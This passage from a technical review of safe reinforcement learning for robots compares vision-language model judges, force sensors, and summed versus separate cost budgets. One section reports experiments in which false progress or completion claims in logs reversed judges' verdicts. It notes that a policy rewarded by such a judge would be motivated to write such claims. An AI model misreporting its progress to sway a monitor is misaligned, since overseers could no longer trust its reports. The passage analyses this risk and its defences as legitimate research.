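InternVL with 6 frames thus gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, although hardly any judge recognised the unsafe frames themselves. Much of the frame-by-frame disagreement could therefore be a matter of timing. (Scores from CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, gave no such advance warning in simulated driving.)

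However, this measure is calculated only from the events, so it leaves out warnings that no event followed. A judge that always answered "potentially unsafe" would miss no events. InternVL with 6 frames classified only 54% of frames correctly, well below the always-safe program, which suggests that its high coverage comes partly from warning too often. In training, too many early warnings would penalize the policy for approaches that it could still have ended safely.

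### Why judges get contact wrong

The gripper often hides the place where contact occurs. From other angles, two objects may overlap in the image without touching. Tabbara and colleagues found that this was the main reason when their safety filter performed poorly. The filter used camera images without depth, and the wrist camera showed little of the arm, so an arm in front of an obstacle looked much like an arm pressing against it. The eleven judges, which did not include this filter, received the same two kinds of view.

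Even when contact is visible, it may not be clear whether a part is secure or how hard the robot is pushing. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The models judged whether the task succeeded, not whether the robot was safe, but both judgments often depend on the same contact. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognised, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model averaged 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that require precise contact.

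When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not remove the bias. A jammed peg that looks seated would therefore probably pass, even though jams produce high forces. Four of the sources include force-torque or audio recordings, but the judges saw only images and the instruction, so the experiment does not show how much a force reading would have helped.

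Image resolution explains some of the errors. A seated peg and a loose one may differ by only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model locate the decisive region and cropped the images to it, which raised the best judge's average from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Sparse frames can miss a contact. If a judge receives 32 frames from a 30-second run, the frames are almost a second apart. A contact that lasts 50 milliseconds, which is typical of the force violations on the table in SafeVLA-Bench, has about a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a frame. The judge may still see the effects of a missed contact, such as a bottle on its side, but not if the contact moved nothing.

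The wording of the prompt can also affect a judge's accuracy. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed judges short clips in which a robot was either making or losing progress on its task. In one version of the prompt, they told the judge to describe the visible changes first and to trust accompanying text only where it matched the images. When the accompanying text was irrelevant, this wording lowered Qwen3.7 Flash's accuracy on clips of lost progress from 78% to 61%.

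If contact is hard to see, judges should disagree about it more often, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models rate task success in videos generated by a learned simulator. Agreement was high on simple tasks but varied more on tasks that involved contact, precise positions, soft objects or stacking. The two models that agreed most reached only moderate agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

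Adding judges does not solve the problem. In *FailBench*, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78 overall, against 0.76 for the best model alone, and only 0.55 on assembly. Judges can also agree and be wrong. The two models whose errors overlapped most both answered "failure" almost regardless of the input, and the other eleven all gave the wrong answer on the same 59 attempts.

### Showing the judge the sensor readings

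A camera cannot measure force, so one remedy is to add the force reading to the judge's prompt. A reading of 30 N would help the judge distinguish a jammed plug from one that is sliding in. The judge could also assess whether the object is fragile enough for that force to damage it.

The closest test of this idea, by Farooq and colleagues, gave mixed results. They added distance data from a laser scanner and motion data from the wheels to the camera images. With 32 frames, Qwen's share of potentially unsafe frames caught rose from 31% to 50%. Across all models and history lengths, however, only 15 of 96 comparisons showed a significant difference, and 8 of those favoured images alone. The judges still missed nearly all the unsafe frames, even though a measured distance had determined many of the labels. Without the threshold, the judges may not have learned much from the distance.

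Text beside the images can also override what the images show. Zhao and Yang took clips in which the robot was losing progress and added one log line stating that it was making progress. As a control, they used a line of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames. A judge might guess the answer from the length of a clip, so they counted only clips on which it answered correctly from the images and gave the opposite answer when the frames ran backwards. The added lines reversed these correct verdicts as follows:

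| Judge | Clips | Reversed with false progress line | Reversed with neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

The judges reversed their verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often with the false line than with the neutral one. On the 56 clips that all three had judged correctly, the effect nearly vanished for Gemini but remained clear for the other two.

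In a harder test, another model wrote eight false claims of completion for each task, and Zhao and Yang selected the first one that worked. When they queried the judges again, the selected claims reversed 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, compared with 7 for unrelated log lines selected the same way. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini. The experiment measured verdicts about progress and did not train a policy, but a policy that writes its own status messages and earns reward from the judge would have an incentive to produce such claims.

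Warning the judges that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. With GPT-6.1 Sol, reversed verdicts fell from 32 to 1. The warning also made the judges less responsive to accurate logs, which no longer helped Gemini. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log when the question is about what the images show. They point out that a log can be false without anyone intending it, as when a controller reports success after the object has slipped from the gripper.

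These log lines were sentences about progress, not force readings, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The risk does, since a faulty reading could sway the judge in the same way. Suppose the robot makes 100 harmful contacts, of which the sensor misses 10 and the judge, using images alone, misses 40. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If the judge then sees the sensor reading and simply copies it some of the time, the results change as follows:

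| | Judge and sensor disagree | Both miss the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never copies the sensor | 42 | 4 |
| Judge copies it half the time | 21 | 7 |
| Judge always copies it | 0 | 10 |

The disagreements disappear and the judge's own misses fall from 40 to 10, but the number of contacts that both the judge and the sensor miss rises from 4 to 10. The judge no longer catches anything that the sensor missed, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the sensor is right.

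Withholding the reading does not guarantee independence either. If the force limit depends on the object, and the software identifies the object with the judge's vision model, one mistake can affect both costs. A model that mistakes an egg for a rubber ball may assign a low cost to a firm grip and also cause the software to set the force limit too high.

A designer can keep most of the benefit of both inputs by querying the judge twice. The first query contains only images, and the software stores the answer before sending a second query that adds the force reading. The designer can then use the first answer to check the sensor, while the second answer can account for what the force means for the object.

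## Adding both costs into one budget

The simplest way to train with both a judge and a force sensor is to add their costs. At each time step the training code computes

c = w_p c_p + w_s c_s,

where c_p is the physical cost, c_s is the semantic cost, and the designer chooses the weights w_p and w_s. One budget and one multiplier then apply to c.

The weights w_p and w_s set how much measured harm counts relative to judged harm. If w_p is 2 and w_s is 1, one step of excessive force counts as much as two steps with water above the laptop. The multiplier λ cannot correct a bad ratio between the weights, because it scales the two penalties to λw_p and λw_s, which keeps their ratio the same throughout training.

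On the desk task, adding the physical budget of 3 and the semantic budget of 8 with equal weights gives a combined budget of 11. Policy A has a physical cost of 2 and a semantic cost of 8, for a total of 10. Policy B has costs of 9 and 1, which also total 10. Both pass, although policy B's physical cost is three times the physical budget. Both also earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one.

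Training may even lead towards a policy like B, because it reduces the total cost wherever doing so loses the least reward. Suppose a policy starts with a physical cost of 9 and a semantic cost of 8, which puts it 6 over budget. Avoiding the laptop loses 0.1 units of reward for each step of cost avoided, and landing gently loses 0.5. The policy therefore loses the least reward by lowering its semantic cost from 8 to 2 and leaving its physical cost at 9. This brings the total to 11, so the multiplier stops rising.

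Changing the weights moves this gap without closing it. If d_p and d_s are the two original budgets and the summed budget is w_p d_p + w_s d_s, a policy with no semantic cost can reach a physical cost of

d_p + (w_s / w_p) d_s

and still pass. A policy with no physical cost can reach a semantic cost of d_s + (w_p / w_s) d_p. A heavier weight on force lowers the first limit and raises the second:

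| Weighting | Summed budget | Policy A | Policy B | Highest physical cost that passes | Highest semantic cost that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Force counts double | 14 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| Force counts tenfold | 38 | 28 | 91 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Each cost divided by its own budget | 2 | 1.67 | 3.13 | 6 | 16 |

The last row is probably the best default when nobody can say how the two harms compare. Dividing each cost by its budget removes the units, and neither of the two costs can exceed twice its own budget, though with five costs the bound would be five times. Lowering the limit on the total to 1 would guarantee that both costs stay within their original budgets, but it would also reject policy A, which meets both budgets.

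Some design decisions change the exchange rate without anyone intending it. Suppose the policy acts 20 times a second and the judge scores one frame a second. If the code adds a semantic cost only on scored frames, that cost has a twentieth of the weight it would have if the code repeated each score until the next one. Replacing a count of steps above the force limit with a sum of excess newtons also changes the exchange rate. The 60 N knock in the earlier force trace would then add 40 units to the total cost instead of 1.

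The judge's errors also affect how much force the policy may use. In the test against a contact log, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless frames. At that rate, a 400-frame desk episode would collect about 19 units of false alarms, which exceeds the combined budget of 11. If a judge flags almost nothing, the policy can use the 8 units allotted to semantic costs for hard landings instead. With separate budgets, both kinds of error would affect only the semantic budget.

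### Five rules under one multiplier

Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA, a policy for a simulated mobile robot with an arm, using one budget for the sum of its costs. Their written rules use neither a model judge nor force measurements, so the work is evidence about adding costs but not about combining a judge with a sensor.

The robot works in computer-generated houses, drawn from 150,000 indoor scenes and furnished from a library of 800,000 object models. It receives two camera views and an instruction, then chooses among 20 actions, such as moving its base 20 cm or rotating its gripper 10 degrees. Its three tasks are to find an object, to pick up an object in front of it, and to do both. Each episode lasts at most 600 steps, and the test houses do not appear in training.

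Five rules each charge a cost of 1 per violation. Besides the corner and blind-spot rules described earlier, they cover:

- disturbing objects in a dense group of movable items
- moving an object that stood so precariously that a tiny push would have shifted it
- touching an item on a list of dangerous equipment, which includes gas and a handsaw

The simulator finds the precarious objects by giving every object a small push and recording which ones move, and then it restores the scene. When a violation spans several steps, training assigns a cost only to the last step.

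Training started from SPOC, a policy that had learned by imitation. The main comparison was FLaRe, a method that improves the same starting policy by reinforcement learning but rewards only task success. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's final cost, which comes to about 2.3 per episode for the task of finding an object. They also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety costs from the reward. The table gives each policy's success rate and average cost per episode:

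| Task | SPOC | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost than FLaRe and 3.85% more success. The cost figure is based on totals, since it matches the reduction found by adding the costs of the three tasks. The hardest task accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total.

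The adjustable multiplier also did better than fixed penalties, with the highest success rate of the settings that met the cost limit. With it, no SafeVLA run in the test had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was about 1/35 of FLaRe's highest. In another test, where unfamiliar goals and instructions made almost every run fail, the average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe and 2.20 for SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues also ran a picking policy on a real two-armed robot and saw it avoid obstacles, but they report no forces or violation counts.

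The total therefore fell a long way. Whether each kind of harm fell is a separate matter, and here the method that Zhang and colleagues state differs from the one they implemented. Their problem statement has a limit bᵢ and a multiplier λᵢ for every cost. In the implementation, the code first adds the costs of all K rules at each step,

cₜ = Σₖ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action. It then applies the usual multiplier update to this total, with a single limit and a single λ. The policy update, which the code divides by 1 + λ to keep it from growing too large, also uses only the total, so nothing in it depends on which rule the policy broke.

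A breakdown by rule shows the consequence. The last column below applies the 20% rule to each cost separately, which Zhang and colleagues did not do:

| Rule | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | 20% of FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 | 1.558 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 | 0.746 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
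| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 | 2.402 |

SafeVLA's total cost is well within 20% of FLaRe's, but three of the five individual costs are not. The cost for dangerous equipment more than tripled, from 0.020 with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues write that all five costs improved, which is true relative to SPOC but not to FLaRe.

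The increase for dangerous equipment may well be chance, because the counts are very small. SafeVLA's figures are all multiples of 0.005, which fits a test of 200 episodes. In that case FLaRe touched dangerous equipment 4 times and SafeVLA 13 times, and the nine extra violations could all come from one robot repeatedly bumping into one stove. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to propose new categories of unsafe behaviour. In a related category, improper contact with electrical appliances, the cost fell from 0.351 under FLaRe to 0.015 under SafeVLA.

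Even so, the summed budget gave training little reason to prevent it. Dangerous equipment made up one six-hundredth of FLaRe's total, so a policy could meet the budget almost entirely by avoiding corners and blind spots. A heavier weight would have helped, but it would have had to be very heavy to change the overall verdict. FLaRe's cost without dangerous equipment is 11.990, and SafeVLA's is 1.705. With a weight of w on dangerous equipment, the totals are equal when

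11.990 + 0.020w = 1.705 + 0.065w,

which gives a w of about 229. SafeVLA is the safer policy unless touching dangerous equipment is as bad as 229 ordinary violations. For a warm stove that seems too high, and for a leaking gas canister it may be too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal, yes-or-no costs are a simplification and that severity depends on the setting.

### A judge's score in the multiplier update

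Tetteh and Fleming ran the closest test of adding a judge's score to a measured cost, using their method VLM-Safe-RL. They used driving and navigation simulators, so the measured cost is the number of time steps in contact with an obstacle or hazard. On some roads it also covers leaving the road. The judge is CLIP, the older image-and-text model mentioned earlier, which they kept unchanged during training.

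The policy drives using state measurements, not images. CLIP scores a rendered picture of the scene at every step or every fourth step. It compares the picture with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The positive and negative scores are the average similarities to each group, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The two scores take different routes. The positive score adds a small bonus to the reward at each step. The negative score enters only the multiplier update, as an average over all the episodes in a batch of 20,000 steps. The multiplier rises when

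g = (J_C − d) + η (m − τ)

is positive and falls when it is negative. Here J_C is the average contact cost per episode, d is the budget of 25, m is the mean negative score, τ is a reference level of 0.5, and η is the weight on the judge.

The multiplier settles when g is zero, so the contact cost that training aims for is

J_C = d + η (τ − m).

With η at 0.01 and a mean score of 0.624, the judge term shifts the budget by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624) = −0.00124, from 25 to 24.99876.

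The same equation, rearranged, is a summed budget with η as the exchange rate:

J_C + ηm = d + ητ.

With η at 0.01, raising the judge's score from 0 to 1 on every frame of every episode would count as much as a hundredth of one time step in contact. Tightening the budget by 10%, or 2.5 units, would require an η of about 20 (2.5 / 0.124), which is 2,000 times the value used.

A larger η would not have helped much either, because the mean score stayed between 0.607 and 0.629 throughout the comparable CLIP runs on the race track. With η at 20, the budget would have tightened by 2.1 to 2.6 units whatever the policy did. A designer could get nearly the same result by setting the budget to 22.5 and switching the judge off.

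Averaging creates a further problem that, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, would affect even a perfect detector. An average over thousands of steps does not record whether an alarm came before or after a collision. The policy is also penalized only for contact, not for the frames that the judge scores as dangerous, and the judge's scores change the size of that penalty very slightly.

The judge term had almost no effect during training. In 8,572 logged batches from 189 runs, it never exceeded 0.005, while the median gap between contact cost and budget was 15.2. The multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run when Tetteh and Fleming recalculated it without the judge term.

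### Mixed results on the road

Tetteh and Fleming compared the full method with the same constrained training without CLIP on MetaDrive and Bullet Safety-Gym. MetaDrive is a traffic simulator whose Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively denser traffic and larger maps. In Bullet Safety-Gym, a small car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget.

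| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Catastrophes fell by 12.2 points on Hard and rose by 18.7 on Easy. The judge term had no real influence on the multiplier, so the main difference between the methods is the reward bonus. The table is therefore mostly evidence about CLIP as a source of reward rather than cost.

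The improvement on Hard is also less certain than its interval indicates. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP training with the same settings, the catastrophe rate on Hard was 27.6% instead of 19.4%, a difference of 8.2 points. On the four random seeds that both sets of runs shared, the difference was 11.5 points.

Some of the safer policies may have driven less. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it, and most of these came from two of the ten training runs. The average reward still improved, but reward and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across all the MetaDrive runs, so the higher reward adds little independent evidence of better driving.

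The problem is clearer on FormulaOne, a simulated race track that Tetteh and Fleming used to examine the method's parts. In 1,000 test episodes on its hardest level, no policy completed even the first of seven stages. Across the six methods tested, average contact cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.978. The unconstrained policy went furthest, travelling 5.69 distance units at a cost of 342, while the full method travelled 2.31 units at a cost of 15.7. Much of the correlation comes from the two methods that travelled furthest, and the other four covered similar distances at quite different costs. Still, a budget on total cost per episode rewards a car for staying put, and it would also reward a robot arm for no longer moving its glasses.

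Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP detected danger before a collision. They took 180 episodes from each of two trained policies and marked every contact-free step that came shortly before a contact, using horizons from 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds). For each score, they calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step before a contact scores higher than a randomly chosen step that is not followed by one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

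All 96 values, which covered four CLIP signals in raw and standardised form, fell between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode gave 0.512 to 0.614, so elapsed time was a better warning than any of the CLIP signals. CLIP's negative score barely varied, with a mean of 0.626 and a standard deviation of 0.0065. These results apply only to CLIP on one race track. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure warning times on MetaDrive. The small vision-language models tested on recordings of real mobile robots did give early warnings, though often too many.

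### The confidence gate

The full method scales the reward bonus by a confidence gate,

κ = |2σ(s(x − c)) − 1|,

where x is the positive similarity minus the negative one, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s and c set the gate's steepness and centre. The gate is near 0 when x is close to c and near 1 when it is far away in either direction. A picture that CLIP finds clearly dangerous therefore opens the gate as wide as one it finds clearly safe.

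On the race track, the average cost at the end of training was 30.5 with the gate and 40.2 without it. Each average comes from three runs, and in one of the three pairs the cost was higher with the gate (44.2) than without it (23.4). A permutation test, which counts how often a random regrouping of the runs gives a difference at least this large, gave a p-value of 0.30. With three runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so the experiment could hardly have provided strong evidence of a difference. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the finished policies again, the costs were 36.8 with the gate and 39.6 without it.

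The gate did detect contact already under way, with an AUC of 0.82 on the middle level of the track and 0.78 on the hardest. However, Tetteh and Fleming tested it on the same frames they had used to fit its settings, and without the fitting the AUCs were 0.13 and 0.34. On the Hard MetaDrive roads the typical gate value was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the gate let almost everything through and probably had little effect on the result there.

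### An earlier version with stronger claims

The paper with these results dates from September 2026. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, had presented an earlier version of the same method in June, under the same name and largely on the same simulators. The later paper withdraws or reverses its main claims:

| Claim | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's danger score before a collision | Rises several steps ahead, shown on one run | No rise in 96 comparisons |
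| Effect of the judge term on the multiplier | Makes it rise noticeably faster | Changes it by at most 0.00036 |
| Catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium | Fall from 41% to 26% | 26% without CLIP, 28% with it |
| Reward on the hardest race track | About 32, within the cost budget | About 0.06 without the CLIP bonus |

The last row shows how a judge's score can mislead when researchers include it in the results they report. The June figure included the bonus that CLIP awarded, and almost none of the figure came from driving. The Medium result changed after new training runs and a stricter test with more episodes and fixed traffic. Both versions drew their test roads from the training pool, so neither measures performance on unfamiliar roads.

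The June version also contains the only figures for a direct sum, which adds the judge's score to the policy's contact cost at each step. Using another constrained training method on the hardest track, Tetteh and Fleming reported catastrophes in 20% of episodes with the sum and 13% with no judge. The September paper omits this comparison and lists the weight on the judge's cost as inactive in every run it reports. It is therefore unclear what the June comparison measured, and it would be unwise to count it as evidence against summing.

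Arithmetic suggests that a direct sum would have failed. The lowest negative score in the 180 diagnostic episodes of the full method was 0.594. At the listed weight of 0.5, the judge alone would add at least 297 units over a 1,000-step episode, against a budget of 25. No policy could meet that budget, and the multiplier would keep rising. A designer would first have to subtract the judge's usual score. Even then, a frame with a negative score one standard deviation above average would add only about 0.003 units, so about 300 such frames would add as much cost as one step of contact.

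Tetteh and Fleming list the shared multiplier as a limitation and do not test a separate one for the judge. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a better judge with a sensible weight would work in a summed budget.

### When one total is the right measure

Because SafeVLA sums its costs, it needs only one critic, while five separate budgets would usually need five. Some of those five would have very little to learn from. At FLaRe's rate of 0.020 violations per episode, a critic for dangerous equipment would receive a nonzero cost in at most one episode in fifty, and its predictions might be too inaccurate to guide the policy.

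With a single budget, the designer also has only that budget and one step size to tune, and can test different budgets with a few training runs. Zhang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. They found that tighter budgets gave lower costs, but the tightest slightly reduced success. Testing the same three levels for each of five separate budgets would involve 243 combinations.

The best argument for a sum applies when the costs share a unit that the designer really cares about, such as the expected cost of damage. Suppose a glass costs $5 and breaks in 2% of the time steps with excessive force. Each such step then costs $0.10 on average. Suppose the laptop costs $1,000 and each step with water above it carries a 0.1% chance of a ruinous spill, which makes $1. The two policies from the desk now look quite different:

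| | Force damage | Water damage | Total per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | $0.20 | $8.00 | $8.20 |
| Policy B | $0.90 | $1.00 | $1.90 |

Policy B exceeds the physical budget threefold, yet it does less than a quarter of the damage. If only money matters here, the sum gives the right answer and the budgets of 3 and 8 were badly chosen, because enforcing them separately would reject the cheaper policy and keep the more expensive one.

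Some harms don't belong in a summed budget. An owner might accept two broken glasses to save a laptop, but few people would accept a burned hand to save any number of glasses. A summed budget with finite weights always permits that exchange at some rate.

The result also depends on estimated probabilities. Policy B is cheaper only if a step above the laptop costs more on average than a step of excessive force. With these prices, that requires a spill risk above 1 in 10,000 per step. A judge's danger score of 0.8 out of 1 is not a spill probability, and a designer who uses it that way may choose the wrong policy.

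## Giving each cost its own budget

With separate budgets, a policy must meet both and can no longer make up for hard landings by steering clear of the laptop. One round of training on the desk task has four steps:

1. The policy runs a batch of episodes, and the code records the reward, the physical cost and the semantic cost of every time step as three separate numbers.
2. Three critics learn from these records to predict the reward, the physical cost and the semantic cost still to come.
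3. The code compares the average physical cost with its budget of 3 and the average semantic cost with its budget of 8, then adjusts the two multipliers.
4. The policy update scores each action by its predicted reward, minus each predicted cost times its multiplier, and makes the better actions more likely.

The costs still end up in a weighted sum in the last step. But training now sets the weights and can change their ratio.

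Policy B, which lands hard but avoids the laptop, shows the difference. Suppose all multipliers start at zero and the step size is 0.1:

| Account | Average cost | Budget | Step size × gap | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: physical | 9 | 3 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate: semantic | 1 | 8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Summed | 10 | 11 | −0.1 | 0 |

The summed budget does not penalize policy B. With separate budgets, each step of excessive force is penalized by 0.6 units of reward. If landing gently gives up 0.5 units for each such step it avoids, as in the earlier example, policy B does better by landing gently. Policy A's costs of 2 and 8 raise neither multiplier.

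In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) train a separate critic for each cost. They explain that if a single critic predicted the weighted total, its target would jump whenever a multiplier changed.

### Budgets in different units

Separate budgets remove the need for an exchange rate between newtons and judge scores, but the designer still has to choose each budget.

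Roy and colleagues, who trained video game characters, express budgets as event rates. Each cost is an indicator that equals 1 when an event occurs in a time step and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time steps with the event. In their smaller test world, the character could spend at most 1% of its time in lava, 10% looking away from a marker and 40% off the ground. A designer can choose these limits without first training a policy to find out what costs are typical.

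If a desk episode lasts 400 steps, the budgets of 3 and 8 correspond to rates of 0.75% and 2%. But a robot that waits another 400 steps with an empty gripper halves both rates without becoming safer. Counting events per glass delivered would avoid this.

A budget can be set as a share of a baseline policy's cost, which works in any unit. SafeVLA used 20% for its single multiplier. This method requires a baseline, and an unsafe one produces a loose budget. False alarms can also make the budget too tight. If the judge flags 60 frames per episode under the baseline and 19 of them are harmless, a 20% budget allows only 12 flagged frames. Even a perfectly safe policy might exceed that if the judge keeps flagging harmless frames at a similar rate.

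A published standard can provide a force limit, such as the 200 N from ISO/TS 15066, but the designer must still decide how often the robot may exceed it. The natural budget for contact with people is zero violations of the limit.

### Evidence from games and driving

Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties on a navigation task. They tested seven weights per penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With one behavioural requirement, every weight produced a policy that satisfied it. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and navigated well, and with three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

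They then gave each requirement its own threshold and multiplier. When they trained the character on one requirement at a time, it met each of the five. With an addition described below, it met all five at once and reached its goal. The game engine reported every event exactly, so the experiment did not test a judge that makes mistakes.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, made a similar comparison in simulated driving. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan a car's path. With learned multipliers, each of three constraints had a target of 99%: no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. These are some of the scores on difficult real-world scenes, where 1 is best:

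| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Separate multipliers, with a critic | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Separate multipliers, no critic | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

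Both versions with separate multipliers broke fewer rules than the fixed weights but made less progress along the route. Neither reached 99% on all three constraints. The tuned weights put 80% of the total on the drivable area and still did worse there than imitation alone.

These experiments compare learned multipliers with fixed weights. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train the same policy once with a summed budget and once with separate budgets, let alone with a model judge and real force data. SafeVLA's breakdown by rule suggests that separate budgets would change the result, but nobody seems to have repeated its training with five multipliers.

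### Signals of different sizes

Separate multipliers don't guarantee that each cost has the influence its multiplier implies. The training method that Girgis and colleagues extend, GRPO, usually has no critic. It runs a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each attempt by its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations. If the code adds the weighted costs before this step, the effective weight of cost k becomes

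λₖ × σₖ / σ_total,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ_total is that of the combined score. Suppose both multipliers are 1, the semantic cost varies by 4 between attempts and the physical cost by 0.5. The semantic cost then has eight times the influence. Changing either multiplier also changes σ_total, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before adding them. In a small grid world with 1% budgets for stepping on lava and for running low on battery, this let the policy use its budgets. Adding them before standardising pushed the rates of both events close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. *SafeDojo* also standardises reward and cost separately, but it has only one cost.

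Standardising can amplify noise when one signal is a judge. CLIP's score barely varies on the race track, so dividing it by its own spread would give its noise as much influence as a real difference in force. When a physical event is rare, its cost may contribute nothing to an update. For example, if no attempt in the group breaks a glass, the breakage cost does not vary.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

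Two budgets that are reasonable separately can be impossible to meet together. For example, the only route around the laptop might end in a cramped corner where the robot cannot set a glass down gently. Perhaps more often, the judge's false alarms alone exceed the semantic budget. At the earlier estimate of about 19 false alarms per episode, even a perfectly careful policy exceeds that budget by about 11. With a step size of 0.1, the semantic multiplier then rises by about 1.1 after every batch, without limit.

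The physical budget is still 3, but its multiplier soon has little effect compared with the semantic one. Separate budgets therefore track each cost separately but don't fully protect one signal from errors in the other, because both multipliers act on the same policy.

Roy and colleagues tested this situation by requiring their character never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced the impossible requirement with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, the critic's errors grew without limit and performance collapsed. They avoided this by making all the weights, including the weight on the reward, add up to 1:

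λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)).

Training adjusts the numbers zₖ instead of the multipliers, which keeps the updates stable but doesn't make an infeasible budget feasible. The reward's corresponding number is a₀. If z is 5 for the semantic cost and 1 for the physical cost, and a₀ is 0, the semantic cost receives about 98% of the weight, the physical cost 2% and the reward less than 1%.

Even feasible budgets can keep an agent from completing its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five requirements together, the character met them but failed to navigate to its goal. They added a sixth requirement, that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and let the multiplier for this requirement also raise the weight on the ordinary reward. The character then met all the requirements and learned the task faster than with the success requirement alone. A minimum delivery rate would serve the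 same purpose on the desk.

### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier can also swing between too high and too low. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the mathematics. If training solved for the best multiplier for the current policy, it would get zero at a physical cost of 2.9 and the maximum permitted value at 3.1.

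Small steps make this switch less abrupt, but the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches 3, the multiplier may be high enough to make the policy overcautious.

Late measurements make this worse. In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues saw significant overshoot when they updated the multipliers very often from large sets of samples, many from earlier versions of the policy. A large judge that scores videos hours after recording could cause the same problem. The wrist force is available immediately, so the physical multiplier could safely change faster than the semantic one.

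One remedy, PID control, adds terms for the current gap and its trend, so that the multiplier can start falling before the cost reaches the budget. Another adds a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, which makes the best response proportional to the violation:

λ = β (C − d) when C is above d, and 0 otherwise.

The drawback is that if the policy lands gently only when the multiplier is at least 0.5, the physical cost must stay above its budget by 0.5/β. With a budget of 3 and β at 0.1, the cost would settle near 8. With β at 5, it would settle near 3.1, but the multiplier would react much more sharply to changes in the cost.

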